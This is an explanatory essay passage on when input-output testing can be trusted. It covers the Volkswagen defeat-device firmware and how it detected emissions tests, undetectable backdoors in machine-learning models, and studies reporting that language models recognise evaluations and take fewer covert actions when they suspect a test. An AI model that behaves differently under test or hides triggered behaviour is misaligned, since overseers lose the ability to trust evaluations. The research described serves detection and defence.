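Here β₀ sets the average risk, each fⱼ is a curve for one feature, such as age, and each fᵢⱼ is a chart for a pair of features. A total of −2.2 means a risk of about 10 per cent, and adding 1 to the total raises the risk to about 23 per cent. The model had 46 features and 10 pairs, so a doctor could look through all 56 graphs. The researchers trained it on 9,847 patients and tested it on another 4,352. Its accuracy was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression, so on these records a readable model did not have to be less accurate.

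The asthma graph again showed a lower risk. Someone could correct this by setting asthma's effect to zero, or by redrawing the graph so that asthma raised the risk. The model also gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspected that early or aggressive treatment explained this too. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* describes similar patterns for chest pain and heart disease that the old rule-based program had missed. The neural network of the 1990s had probably learned them too, without anyone knowing.

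The graphs did not explain these patterns. The graph for asthma shows only that the model lowers its estimate for asthmatic patients. Someone had to know what asthma does to the lungs to see that this was dangerous, and had to know where hospitals sent asthmatic patients before they could explain it. The researchers learned what to ask by opening the model, but the pattern came from how hospitals treated these patients.

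### What an experiment could have shown

The researchers could have found the asthma rule without opening the neural network, by giving it the same patient's details twice and changing only whether the patient had asthma. If the predicted risk was lower with asthma, the network had learned the rule. Making one such change to each of the 46 features for all 4,352 test patients takes about 200,000 predictions, which a computer can make quickly. Changing every pair of features would take about 4.5 million.

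This is an input-output experiment, and for single features it can reveal much the same thing as reading the graphs. A dangerous pattern is harder to find this way if it involves several features at once. Even if every feature had only two values, 46 of them would allow 2⁴⁶ combinations, or about 70 trillion, so the experimenter would have to choose which to try. The experiment also doesn't show whether a fall in predicted risk is an error or a real medical benefit.

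An experiment on patients could have settled that question. Suppose doctors had randomly assigned 100 asthmatic patients to intensive care and 100 to treatment at home. With the invented figures above, about 5 of the first group and 20 of the second would have died. Doctors would then have known not to send such patients home, even if nobody could explain why, but about 15 patients would have died whom intensive care would have saved. Caruana and colleagues note that it is usually unethical to change or randomise patients' care for this purpose, so people who build medical models must rely on existing records.

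A less harmful alternative would be to look for hospitals that had kept asthmatic patients on ordinary wards. Their records might show how much of the survival was due to intensive care. But a researcher would look for such hospitals only if she already suspected that the treatment mattered, and she would need to check that their asthmatic patients had been just as ill.

### Choosing which past cases to use

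When conditions change, more input-output data can be enough if someone can safely test the system under the new conditions, or if those conditions have already occurred elsewhere. A carmaker with no data on driving in snow can test its cars in snow. A factory with a new kind of load can run the plant at that load and adjust the controller. Nobody then needs to know why the behaviour changes, as long as the trials include the conditions that matter and the system does not change again in response to the results.

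When a trial is too dangerous or the conditions have never occurred, people still have to rely on past cases and decide which ones resemble the new case. Every new case resembles some past ones in some respects. A steel ball dropped from an aeroplane has the same shape as one dropped from a roof, but it is more like a feather dropped from a roof in how much the air slows it down. The feather may be the better guide to how long the ball takes to fall, but only someone who knows about air resistance has a reason to choose it.

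A used-car buyer who plans to tow a caravan over a mountain pass in August faces the same choice. If he can't try the pass first, he can ask how other cars of the same model have managed it, as long as they have similar engines and cooling systems, whatever their colour. If a mechanic then finds that this car's radiator is half blocked, the buyer should give little weight to those cars' success and more to how cars of any make have coped when towing uphill with a blocked radiator.

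## What if a system behaves differently when it is tested?

If a system behaves differently when someone tests it, the results may be a poor guide to how it behaves the rest of the time. A manufacturer may gain a lot from a product that does well in tests, and can sometimes build it to detect them. A used car with a cracked hose doesn't pose this problem, because the hose is just as cracked on a test drive as on a mountain pass. Neither do the pneumonia records, which nobody arranged to mislead a computer.

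Norbert Wiener distinguished two kinds of opponent, which he called devils. As Najafi and Galison explain, the Augustinian devil can calculate but cannot change the rules. Nature is this kind of opponent, because its laws are hard to discover but do not change to outwit scientists. The Manichean devil will bluff or change strategy to win, like a general who feints to the left and attacks on the right.

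Black-box testing suits the first kind of opponent. Ashby's experimenter assumes that the box will follow the same rules after he stops recording its behavior, and the limit of 3/n on the failure rate after n clean tests depends on the tests being a fair sample of use. Wiener's predictor modeled the enemy pilot as part of nature. A pilot who knew how the predictor worked could have swerved in a regular pattern until the guns fired, then broken the pattern.

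### The Volkswagen diesels

Before a carmaker can sell a car in the United States, the car has to pass an emissions test. A technician drives it on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays in place, and follows a fixed schedule of speeds. The main American schedule, FTP-75, imitates an 11.04-mile city drive with frequent stops and lasts about 31 minutes. The schedule and the other test conditions are public, so that any laboratory can repeat the test and every manufacturer faces the same one.

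In 2012 the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, began looking for someone to measure what European-designed diesel cars emitted on American roads. Engineers at West Virginia University took on the work for about $69,000, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016). They put portable measuring equipment in three cars and drove them on five California routes covering motorways, city streets and mountain roads.

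Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, reported the results without naming the cars' makers. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later identified the two worst as Volkswagens. The pollutants in question were nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, and the legal limit was about 0.043 grams per kilometre. As multiples of that limit, the cars emitted:

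| Car | On the laboratory cycle | On the road |
|---|---|---|
| First Volkswagen | 0.5 | 15 to 35 |
| Second Volkswagen | 0.4 | 5 to 20 |
| Third car | not part of these laboratory tests | 1 or less, but about 10 on mountain roads |

The first Volkswagen therefore emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much on the road as in the laboratory.

Some innocent explanations did not fit the results. The engineers had checked all three cars for fault codes and found none. They started the road tests with warm engines, which normally emit less than the cold engine at the start of the laboratory cycle. The first car emitted more while it was burning soot out of its exhaust filter, but only by 19 to 90 per cent, far too little to explain a factor of 15.

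The second Volkswagen's emissions averaged six times the limit on a journey of nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State. But they stayed below the limit on flat stretches with the cruise control set to 120 kilometres an hour. A road tester who measured only those stretches would have found nothing wrong.

### From a discrepancy to a confession

The measurements did not prove that anyone had cheated. Thompson and colleagues drew conclusions only about the three cars and did not claim to know the cause. Large gaps between laboratory and road emissions later turned out to be common in Europe. According to an article from the University of Michigan, the British, German and French governments tested almost 150 diesel models on the road, and about 90 per cent exceeded the limit they had met in the laboratory. Their makers claimed legal exemptions, which apply in some conditions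 that strain an engine. From the outside, a car that reduces its emission controls to protect the engine can look much like one that reduces them because the test is over.

American regulators confronted Volkswagen with the findings in May 2014, according to Daly and Krisher (2015) in *EPA to change diesel tests to thwart VW-like cheating*. The company recalled cars late that year, but the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found little improvement. Volkswagen admitted what it had done only in September 2015, after the EPA and its Californian counterpart refused to approve its 2016 diesel models for sale.

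The cars contained software that made their emission controls less effective in normal driving. The legal term for this is a defeat device. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, about 590,000 cars in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016, had such software and emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen said that 11 million cars worldwide had it. In January 2017 the company agreed to plead guilty to three charges and pay a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion.

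### How the software detected a test

The confession established that the software existed, but few technical details were public until Contag, Li and colleagues (2017) examined the firmware, the program stored in the engine's control unit, in *How They Did It*. They also used the manufacturer's function sheets, diagrams of the program that had leaked to car enthusiasts who modify their engines. They could not be certain that the sheets were authentic, but they checked that key parts matched the code.

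When the engine started, the software assumed that the car was being tested and looked for evidence that it was not, so it did not have to recognise a test with certainty. Mistaking ordinary driving for a test only made the car run cleanly on the road for a while, whereas missing a real test could have exposed the scheme.

A signal called the "acoustic condition" recorded the result. It could switch on at the start of a journey if the coolant, fuel and oil were between −50 and 140°C and the air pressure was at least 795 hectopascals, which is typical of an altitude of about 2,000 metres. Almost any journey meets these conditions. The software then checked the distance the car had covered at each moment since it set off against upper and lower limits for each of several official tests. Once the car had gone outside the limits for every test, the signal switched off for the rest of the journey.

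For example, a driver who joins a motorway and travels at 110 kilometres an hour covers the full distance of FTP-75 in less than ten minutes instead of 31, and is soon far above the upper curve for that test. A driver in slow traffic might stay between the curves for longer.

Some firmware from December 2014 also checked the steering wheel. Its distance limits were looser so that they matched more tests, but this made ordinary drives more likely to fall within them too. With these limits, the firmware also ruled out a test if the driver turned the wheel more than 20 degrees from straight ahead for over a second, because a car on rollers doesn't need steering. Contag and colleagues note that Californian regulators were already investigating Volkswagen when the company released this version.

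The engine used one group of settings when the signal was on and another when it was off. The settings differed, among other things, in how much exhaust gas the engine drew back in. Recirculating more gas reduces nitrogen oxides but produces more soot, which wears out the exhaust filter. According to a complaint by New York's attorney general that Contag and colleagues cite, Volkswagen's filter could last only 50,000 miles in normal use, but the company had to meet a standard of 120,000. Running the engine less cleanly on the road reduced the wear.

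### What inspection proved, and what it could miss

The curves were much stronger evidence of intent than the road measurements. A rule that protects an engine from heat or strain might depend on temperature or load, but it would not need to compare the journey with several countries' official test schedules. The researchers also found that the scheme had grown. In a function sheet from October 2005, the acoustic condition affected only fuel injection and involved no test curves. The curves appeared in 2007, and by 2009 the signal affected nine or ten parts of the engine's control system.

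Contag and colleagues then wrote a program to search for the device in other firmware. It looked for places where the code read two curves at the same time value and checked whether a distance lay between the two results. It then compared those curves with known tests. Of 963 firmware images, it analysed 924 successfully and found the device in 406. In 73 of these, the manufacturer had disabled every curve. The analysis averaged less than two minutes per image, which the researchers estimate is at least a hundred times faster than testing a car on rollers.

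The program could find only code that matched journeys to test curves. The researchers found a simpler mechanism by hand in the firmware of a Fiat 500X. In that car, one schedule for cleaning the part that traps nitrogen oxides could operate only during the first 1,600 seconds (about 27 minutes) after the engine started. After that, cleaning became less frequent. Contag and colleagues called this a defeat device because standard tests last about that long. Fiat Chrysler had denied that its diesels could detect a laboratory test. A timer does not detect a test, but it can be set to match a test's usual length.

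A defeat device doesn't need elaborate software. From 1991 to 1995, General Motors sold Cadillacs that used a richer fuel mixture when the air conditioning was on. The richer mixture kept the engine from stalling but produced too much carbon monoxide. Emissions tests at the time took place with the air conditioning off, so they did not reveal the problem. The company paid an $11 million fine.

### Triggers that nobody finds by chance

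Road tests exposed the Volkswagens because the cars polluted in ordinary driving. Other hidden behaviour may need a trigger so rare that it doesn't come up in tests or normal use, so the behaviour stays hidden until someone who knows the trigger uses it. A keypad lock with a million codes is a small-scale example, since a patient tester could try them all in two months.

Suppose instead that a program works properly on every input except one particular string of 128 bits. There are 2¹²⁸ such strings, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. At a billion trials a second, trying them all would take

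3.4 × 10³⁸ ÷ (10⁹ × 3.2 × 10⁷) ≈ 10²² years,

where 3.2 × 10⁷ is the number of seconds in a year. This is about 800 billion times the age of the universe. A tester who tried random strings at this rate for a century would have about one chance in 10²⁰ of hitting the trigger. As with the lock, he would learn almost nothing about whether a trigger exists, while an enemy who knew the string could make the program fail at the first attempt.

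Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, for some planted faults, a tester can't do better than random guessing by studying how the program responds to similar inputs. They imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model but plants a fault, or backdoor, that lets anyone with a secret key get a loan approved by slightly changing the application, for instance in the last digits of the amount. The bank can check the model's accuracy on past applications and find nothing wrong.

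Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a dishonest trainer can add such a fault to any model of this kind. Without the key, no one can feasibly find even one input on which the altered model and the original give different answers, even if they can query both. For some types of model, they proved that the bank cannot feasibly tell whether the model contains a backdoor even with white-box access, including a complete description of the model and its training data.

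The proofs depend on standard cryptographic assumptions that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any practical computer to solve. The result about inspection covers particular types of fairly simple model, and Goldwasser and colleagues describe it as a proof of concept. It does not show that inspection must fail for the much larger models behind chatbots. It also concerns faults that somebody planted deliberately and with great skill, whereas anyone who could read Volkswagen's firmware could see its device.

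A user who cannot find such a fault may still be able to prevent it or make it harmless. He could require proof that the trainer followed the agreed procedure, although this is difficult when he is also paying the trainer for expertise. He could also add random noise to each input, which may disrupt the small changes that activate the fault. But he must know roughly how large those changes are, and a trainer who expects the noise can plan for it. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by Goldwasser and three co-authors on removing backdoors without first detecting them.

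### AI models that recognise tests

Volkswagen's software behaved differently during tests because engineers programmed it to. A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, may do something similar even if no one intended it. Its training text includes descriptions of how researchers test AI, and test questions often look artificial, so the model may be able to detect when it is being tested.

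How often models recognise tests depends on how researchers measure it. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked each model how likely each one was to come from a test. Given a random example from a test and another from real use, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had a 0.83 chance of giving the test the higher estimate. Guessing would score 0.5, and the human comparison group scored 0.92. These scores measure how well a model can recognise a test when asked, but it might never consider the question otherwise.

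Developers also count how often models mention, without being asked, that they might be in a test. In its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a report published with the model, the AI company Anthropic said that the model did this in about 13 per cent of transcripts from one set of automated safety tests. The model may have recognised tests more often than that, because models do not necessarily write down everything that affects their answers. The figure also depends on how realistic the tests were, so it is not comparable with Needham and colleagues' 0.83. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by a large group of experts, concluded that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often than before.

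Recognition matters for testing only if it changes what the model does. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) looked for such an effect in two OpenAI models they had trained to stop taking covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information from the user. In tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent in one model and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent in the other. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed such remarks from the reasoning and rarer when they added them. They therefore could not rule out that some of the improvement came from the models recognising the tests.

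In a similar experiment, Anthropic's researchers weakened the patterns of activity inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that seemed to represent being tested. In some cases the model then behaved worse. Neither experiment measures how differently the models behave with real users, but both are evidence that tests a model can recognise may make its behaviour look better than it is.

### Tests that are harder to detect

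A defeat device relies on some difference between testing and use, and testers can remove many of these differences. A week after accusing Volkswagen, the EPA told all manufacturers in a letter, *EPA Conducted Confirmatory Testing* (Bunker, 2015), that it might test any vehicle under conditions that drivers could reasonably be expected to meet, in addition to the standard cycles. The EPA also reminded them that they had to supply production cars on request, which makes it harder to prepare a special car for the test.

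If a system cannot detect when someone is observing it, the ordinary statistics apply again. Suppose a car turns down its emission controls on 10 per cent of journeys, and inspectors secretly measure 30 journeys chosen at random. They have only about a 4 per cent chance of missing the cheating. A manufacturer could reduce the risk of being caught by cheating on fewer journeys, but would then gain less.

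A manufacturer could reduce the risk by cheating on fewer journeys, but would then gain less from it.

Varying a test can also provide evidence about the cause. A technician could run the official cycle on rollers twice, turning the steering wheel only the second time. If emissions rose sharply, the need to protect the engine would be an unlikely explanation. The technician doesn't need access to the firmware, but does have to guess that the steering wheel might matter. ICCT's *VW defeat devices* describes a seven-step method for detecting suspicious changes in emission controls by testing vehicles. The group tried the method on two Mercedes-Benz C-Class cars.

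Road tests are harder to repeat than a laboratory cycle because their results vary with traffic, weather and the driver, and a manufacturer can dispute them more easily. They also cost money. The EPA already had portable equipment but was using it on heavy lorries. Daly and Krisher report that Chris Grundler, an EPA official, said diesel cars produced far less than 1 per cent of vehicle emissions of nitrogen oxides and similar pollutants, and that the agency had to decide where to spend its resources.

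Observing a system in real use avoids the need to imitate that use. Waymo's crash record, for example, comes from ordinary journeys, so its software has no separate test to detect. An AI developer can examine a sample of a model's real conversations, or build tests from real requests so that fewer details distinguish them from real use. But observing a system in use reveals a fault only after it has started to do harm. Volkswagen's first American cars with the device were 2009 models, and drivers had been using them for about five years when the university published its measurements.

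Secret and varied observation also does little to reveal a very rare trigger. Inspectors could follow a million ordinary loan applications through the bank's model without seeing the backdoor, because nobody had used the key on any of them. They might notice it only after someone used the key, and then the bank would see an approved application that looked almost the same as one it would have refused.

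## Is a reliable record enough for knowledge and trust?

If a system has passed many fair tests that it had no way to detect, its users can expect most of its answers to be right. It is less clear whether they know that a particular answer is right if they cannot say how the system reached it. Philosophers argued about cases like this before applying them to computers. A good record can be enough, but somebody needs evidence of that record from a source other than the system.

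### Goldman's answer

On a traditional view, people with a justified belief can defend it by giving reasons. In *What Is Justified Belief?*, Goldman (1979) proposed instead that a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs. Philosophers call this view reliabilism. Eyesight, memory and careful reasoning usually lead to true beliefs, while guesswork and wishful thinking often lead to false ones.

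Goldman treated these processes much as an engineer treats a black box. He defined a process as something that turns certain inputs into certain outputs, in this case beliefs. He did not require a process to be right every time or say exactly how reliable it had to be. He also allowed for degrees of justification. Someone who thinks he has seen a mountain goat is better justified if the animal was 30 yards away than if he glimpsed it in the distance.

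Reasoning needs a separate rule, because good reasoning from false premises can lead to a false conclusion. Goldman therefore judged a way of reasoning by how often it leads to true conclusions when its premises are true. By this standard, if a gun director aims wrongly because its crew entered the wrong range, the error doesn't count against its reliability.

Goldman's theory does not require people to know that their beliefs are justified. A man may remember the year of Lincoln's birth long after he has forgotten where he learned it. If he learned it from good evidence, Goldman would still count the belief as justified, even though the man can no longer defend it.

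A belief can be justified without being knowledge. Reliable processes sometimes produce false beliefs, and nobody can know something false. In 1963 Edmund Gettier showed that even a justified true belief can fall short of knowledge. For example, a woman may read the correct time from a clock without realizing that it stopped exactly 12 hours earlier.

### Norman and Truetemp

The best-known objection to reliabilism is that a source can be reliable without its user having any reason to think so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) describes an example that Laurence BonJour published in 1980. Norman has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance, but no evidence for or against his having it or such powers existing. One day he comes to believe that the President is in New York City, though he sees and hears nothing to support this. BonJour considered the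 belief unjustified, even though it comes from a reliable process.

In 1990, Keith Lehrer gave an example that uses a machine instead of clairvoyance. A surgeon secretly implants a device in Mr Truetemp's head that measures the temperature accurately and turns each reading into a thought. The device is a black box that Truetemp doesn't even know he has. He thinks that it is 104 degrees, and it is, but he accepts the thought without wondering where it came from. Lehrer concluded that Truetemp has correct information but doesn't know the temperature.

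Goldman had dealt with a related problem in 1979. In his example, Jones's parents tell him that he had amnesia when he was seven and that his memories of that age are false. They are lying, but he has excellent reason to trust them. He still believes his memories. Goldman considered these beliefs unjustified, because Jones would have given them up if he had considered the evidence properly. A reliabilist could treat Norman the same way by supposing that he has ordinary grounds for distrusting beliefs with no apparent source, but BonJour had tried to exclude such grounds from his example.

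In a later reply, Goldman suggested that people who judge these cases keep mental lists of processes they have found reliable and unreliable. Clairvoyance resembles processes on the unreliable list, so they call Norman's belief unjustified even after hearing that his power works. This may explain their judgement, but it doesn't show whether they are right.

Jack Lyons revised the theory itself, arguing that a belief not based on inference is justified only if it comes from a system that developed through both learning and innate constraints, as eyesight does. Truetemp's implant would fail this condition, and so would Norman's power if he had acquired it suddenly.

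A small change to Lehrer's story suggests a simpler diagnosis, that Truetemp's belief is unjustified because he has no evidence that such beliefs are reliable. Suppose he notices his odd thoughts and checks 300 of them against an ordinary thermometer. All are correct, which by the 3/n rule is good evidence that at most one in 100 is wrong. Most people would now accept that his next belief about the temperature is justified, even though he still has no idea how the thoughts arise or that there is a device in his head.

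### Checking a fuel gauge against itself

A person can also collect what looks like a record without collecting any evidence. In an example by Jonathan Vogel, a driver called Roxanne believes whatever her fuel gauge shows, although she has no prior reason to think it is accurate. When the gauge reads "full", she believes the tank is full and notes that the gauge was right this time. After doing this many times, she concludes that the gauge is reliable.

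Her mistake is clear from the odds. Whether the gauge works or is stuck, it will always agree with her belief about the tank, because she got that belief from the gauge. Each agreement therefore multiplies the odds that the gauge works by 1 ÷ 1, which leaves them unchanged. Suppose she instead measures the fuel with a rod, and that a faulty gauge would agree with the rod only one time in four. If a working gauge always agrees, five agreements multiply the odds by

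4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 1,024.

If the gauge is accurate, simple reliabilism seems to justify Roxanne's conclusion, since she reached it through reliable processes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this difficulty affects any theory that lets people rely on a source before they have reason to think it is reliable. A theory that forbids this seems to lead to widespread scepticism, because people would have to check their eyesight before using it to check anything else. One proposed solution is to reject investigations like Roxanne's, which could never have counted against the gauge.

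As long as her gauge is accurate, Roxanne will run out of petrol no more often than a driver who has tested hers with a rod. But only the driver who has tested her gauge can give anyone else a good reason to rely on it for a journey across a desert. This difference matters for people who answer to others. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* argues that people responsible for a computer system have to assess whether it deserves to be trusted, and cannot simply assume that its results are correct, because an error could have serious moral and legal consequences.

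### Which record counts?

Even a well-tested process can have several records, depending on how broadly we describe it. In an example by Earl Conee and Richard Feldman, Smith looks out of his window on a sunny afternoon and sees a maple tree. We could describe the process he used as perception, as vision, or as seeing a maple in good light. Each of these may be right a different proportion of the time, and reliabilism doesn't specify which proportion determines whether his belief is justified. Philosophers call this the generality problem. Goldman foresaw it in 1979, when he noted that a process described narrowly enough occurs only once, which makes it either completely reliable or completely unreliable.

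The choice can matter a great deal in practice. Suppose, with invented figures, that a program reads 10,000 chest X-rays and gets 95 per cent right. Of these, 9,000 came from fixed machines, and it was right about 98 per cent of them. The other 1,000 came from portable machines, and it was right about only 68 per cent:

(0.9 × 98) + (0.1 × 68) = 95.

A doctor with an X-ray from a portable machine would be wrong to rely on the 95 per cent figure. But if she keeps dividing the cases by hospital, age and day of the week, she will eventually have only her own patient's case left.

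Erik Olsson proposes judging reliability using the categories that people naturally choose. When psychologists asked people to name objects, about 530 of 540 answers were the same middle-level word, such as "dog" instead of "animal" or "labrador". Another study found similar agreement about how characters in short film clips had formed their beliefs. Olsson's proposal may explain how people ordinarily judge reliability, but it would not help the doctor, because the natural category is probably "reading an X-ray", which gives the misleading figure.

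James Beebe proposes dividing the cases only by factors that are statistically relevant to whether the answer is right. The doctor would then separate portable from fixed machines but ignore the day of the week. Critics reply that if every error has some cause, she could keep finding relevant factors until each group contained only right answers or only wrong ones, and calling an answer reliable would then mean only that it was true.

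Lyons proposes describing the process together with the conditions that regularly affect it, such as the lighting when someone uses their eyes. This is close to an engineer's idea of operating conditions. For the X-ray program, someone would have to find out which conditions matter. Comparing error rates could reveal the effect of portable machines, but only if somebody had recorded which machine took each image. An engineer who knew that the program depended on sharp contrast would have a reason to record the machine, much as Hausman's mechanic has a reason to look at the cooling hose.

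Goldman later argued that people can often call a process reliable without describing it exactly. His example is Geraldine, a basketball player who sinks more than 80 per cent of her shots. Her friend Henry can see that she has a reliable technique, even if he can't say how she grips the ball or picks her angle. Goldman's point is correct but limited, because Henry has seen her play only in a gym. To judge whether she would do as well outdoors in a wind, he would need to know more about her technique or watch her try.

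### When even the programmer cannot follow

Norman and Truetemp have no access to the source of their beliefs, but people may have complete access to a large computer program and still be unable to follow what happens in it. *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) discusses two definitions by the philosopher Paul Humphreys. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know "all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process". It is essentially epistemically opaque to the person if their nature makes it impossible to know all of these elements.

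Ordinary opacity can disappear when someone learns more. Durán and Formanek give the example of a program that only displays the words "hello world". The program is opaque to someone who knows nothing about computers, but someone who understands the computer's circuits and writes the program in machine code can justify every step it takes.

Essential opacity depends on human limits. A simulation that runs for an hour at a billion steps a second takes 3.6 trillion steps. A person who checked one step every second without sleeping would need about 114,000 years. A mathematician can in principle check a proof line by line, but nobody can do this for the simulation. The run is essentially opaque even to a programmer who wrote every line of the code and for whom the program is therefore a white box.

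Julian Newman argues that good engineering can prevent opacity, because a well-designed program consists of separate modules that people can check and correct. Durán and Formanek agree that such practices help, but point out that programmers build modules partly to hide details from one another, so that someone working on one part can ignore how the others work. Good design can therefore leave each programmer knowing less about the whole program.

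### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Formanek adapted Goldman's theory to simulations and called the result computational reliabilism. Researchers are justified in believing a simulation's results, without having to follow its steps, if the simulation is a reliable process, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. Unlike Goldman, Durán and Formanek also require reasons for thinking that the methods used to establish reliability are themselves reliable. For example, a simulation may depend on a random number generator, and its results may be worthless if the numbers are not really random. Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where this chain of reasons ends.

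They list four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable. Most of these depend to some extent on knowledge of the simulation's internals, though they describe all four as external to it.

The strongest source combines verification and validation. Verification checks that the program solves the modellers' equations correctly, without coding mistakes or large rounding errors. This requires knowing the equations and, for many of the checks, the code. Validation compares the results with real-world measurements. This input-output test does not require looking inside the program, as long as the measurements cover the conditions in which people will use the simulation.

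Robustness analysis, in which researchers look for results that several different models share, is another source of evidence. Marco Ajelli and colleagues compared two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one of individual people and their contacts and the other of regions connected by travel. The epidemics peaked at nearly the same time in both, although the share of the population infected was 5 to 10 per cent larger in the regional model. As with Knight and Leveson's separately written programs, agreement is good evidence only if the models don't contain the same mistake, and someone has to examine the models' assumptions to rule that out.

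Researchers can also draw on a history of successes and failures. An engineer simulating a computer network can choose a technique that has worked in earlier simulations of similar networks. But he can use this record only if he knows which techniques his program contains.

The last source is expert knowledge, which experts use to choose the assumptions and judge whether the results are plausible. Durán and Formanek consider this weak evidence by itself, because experts can have idiosyncratic views. They add that climate scientists have to rely on it more than others do, because they lack the data for thorough validation. An expert who approves a climate model's assumptions is judging what is inside the model.

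Durán's *Beyond transparency* (2025) restates the theory, renames such sources "reliability indicators" and again places them outside the algorithm. On this account, an algorithm is reliable if it usually gives true outputs, and people must have used these indicators when specifying, coding and maintaining it. People who specify and code an algorithm usually know a lot about its structure. The theory therefore shows that users need not know the internals and that nobody needs to trace a whole computation, but not that a simulation could be trustworthy if nobody had ever known what was in it.

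A neural network trained to read X-rays depends more heavily on validation. It has no equations describing the disease, so verification can show that the programmers carried out the training as intended, but not that what the network learned is correct. Its developers therefore rely mainly on comparing its answers with known diagnoses.

### Rare errors that ruin a life

Humphreys objected that a few errors can matter more than high average accuracy. He argued that if an algorithm for identifying criminal suspects from their faces were nearly always right but misidentified even one person, the error would be so serious that people should stop calling the algorithm reliable. At an accuracy of 99.99 per cent, half a million searches would still produce about 50 wrong answers.

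Durán has defended computational reliabilism against this objection. Any reliabilist can also reply by separating believing a result from acting on it. A detective may be justified in believing that the algorithm has found the right person but not in arresting that person without other evidence. The same accuracy could be more than enough for sorting holiday photographs. This reply leaves reliabilism intact, but it means that a justified belief in a system's output is not always enough to justify acting on it.

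### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

Doctors have long prescribed treatments without knowing why they work. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it relieved pain. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London used this history to argue against a general rule that AI systems in medicine must be explainable. He argued that in such cases the evidence that a treatment works is often much better than any theory of why it works.

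London also gave examples of theories that misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer because they believed this would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, even though their developers usually have some theory of how they should work. London concluded that always preferring simpler but less accurate systems would lead to more deaths.

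The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began in the 1980s, is stronger evidence for his point. People who have extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, effectively suppressed the extra beats. If the beats helped cause the deaths, suppressing them should have saved lives.

The investigators first gave each patient a drug to see whether it suppressed the extra beats. It did in 1,727 of 2,309 patients, or 75 per cent, according to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989). They then randomly assigned these patients, for whom the drugs seemed to be working, to an active drug or a placebo. After an average of ten months, 7.7 per cent of the patients taking encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 3.0 per cent of those taking a placebo, and the investigators stopped that part of the trial.

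NEJM Journal Watch (1991) gives the final totals as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. The causes of death were:

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Causes unrelated to the heart | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The difference is 4.8 percentage points, or about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Among 20 such patients, a doctor would have expected one or two deaths with the drugs and about one without them, so she could hardly have noticed the harm from her own experience. Nonfatal problems such as fainting and chest pain were about equally common in both groups, so they would not have revealed the harm either. The investigators could not say why the drugs had killed people, but they did not need to know why to stop giving them.

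Doctors correctly observed the drugs' effect on extra beats with a heart monitor, and that was an input-output finding too. The mistake was to use a theory to infer from it the drugs' effect on another output, death. *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages* uses the trial to illustrate why researchers prefer to measure directly what matters to patients.

### What mechanisms add to a trial

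The philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued in 2007 that establishing a cause in medicine normally requires evidence of a mechanism as well as evidence that the cause makes a difference. Defenders of this view can point out that the theory behind the arrhythmia drugs was incomplete. Doctors knew that extra beats and sudden death went together, but they had not established that the beats caused the deaths or ruled out other effects of the drugs. On this view, the trial is evidence only against relying on a poorly supported mechanism.

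Mechanisms also help with the medical version of the generality problem, which is deciding which patients a trial's result applies to. Everyone in the trial had had a heart attack within the previous two years, but doctors and guidelines later extended the warning to people with many other kinds of heart disease. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that they often went beyond what the trial had tested. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* attributes the extra deaths to scarring and a continuing shortage of blood in the heart muscle. If this explanation is right, the drug may be less dangerous for patients who have neither.

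The evidence for such patients is weaker than the trial's. *Narrow therapeutic index drugs* cites a comparison of 236 people who took flecainide for rhythm disorders that begin above the heart's main pumping chambers with 154 patients at a research clinic. Survival over six years did not differ significantly, and the review concludes that the trial's result does not extend to patients like these. But the comparison was not randomized, and it was so small that it could easily have missed a moderate increase in deaths. The proposed mechanism is a good reason to run a new trial in such patients, but it cannot replace one, because a plausible mechanism had also supported the drugs in the first place.

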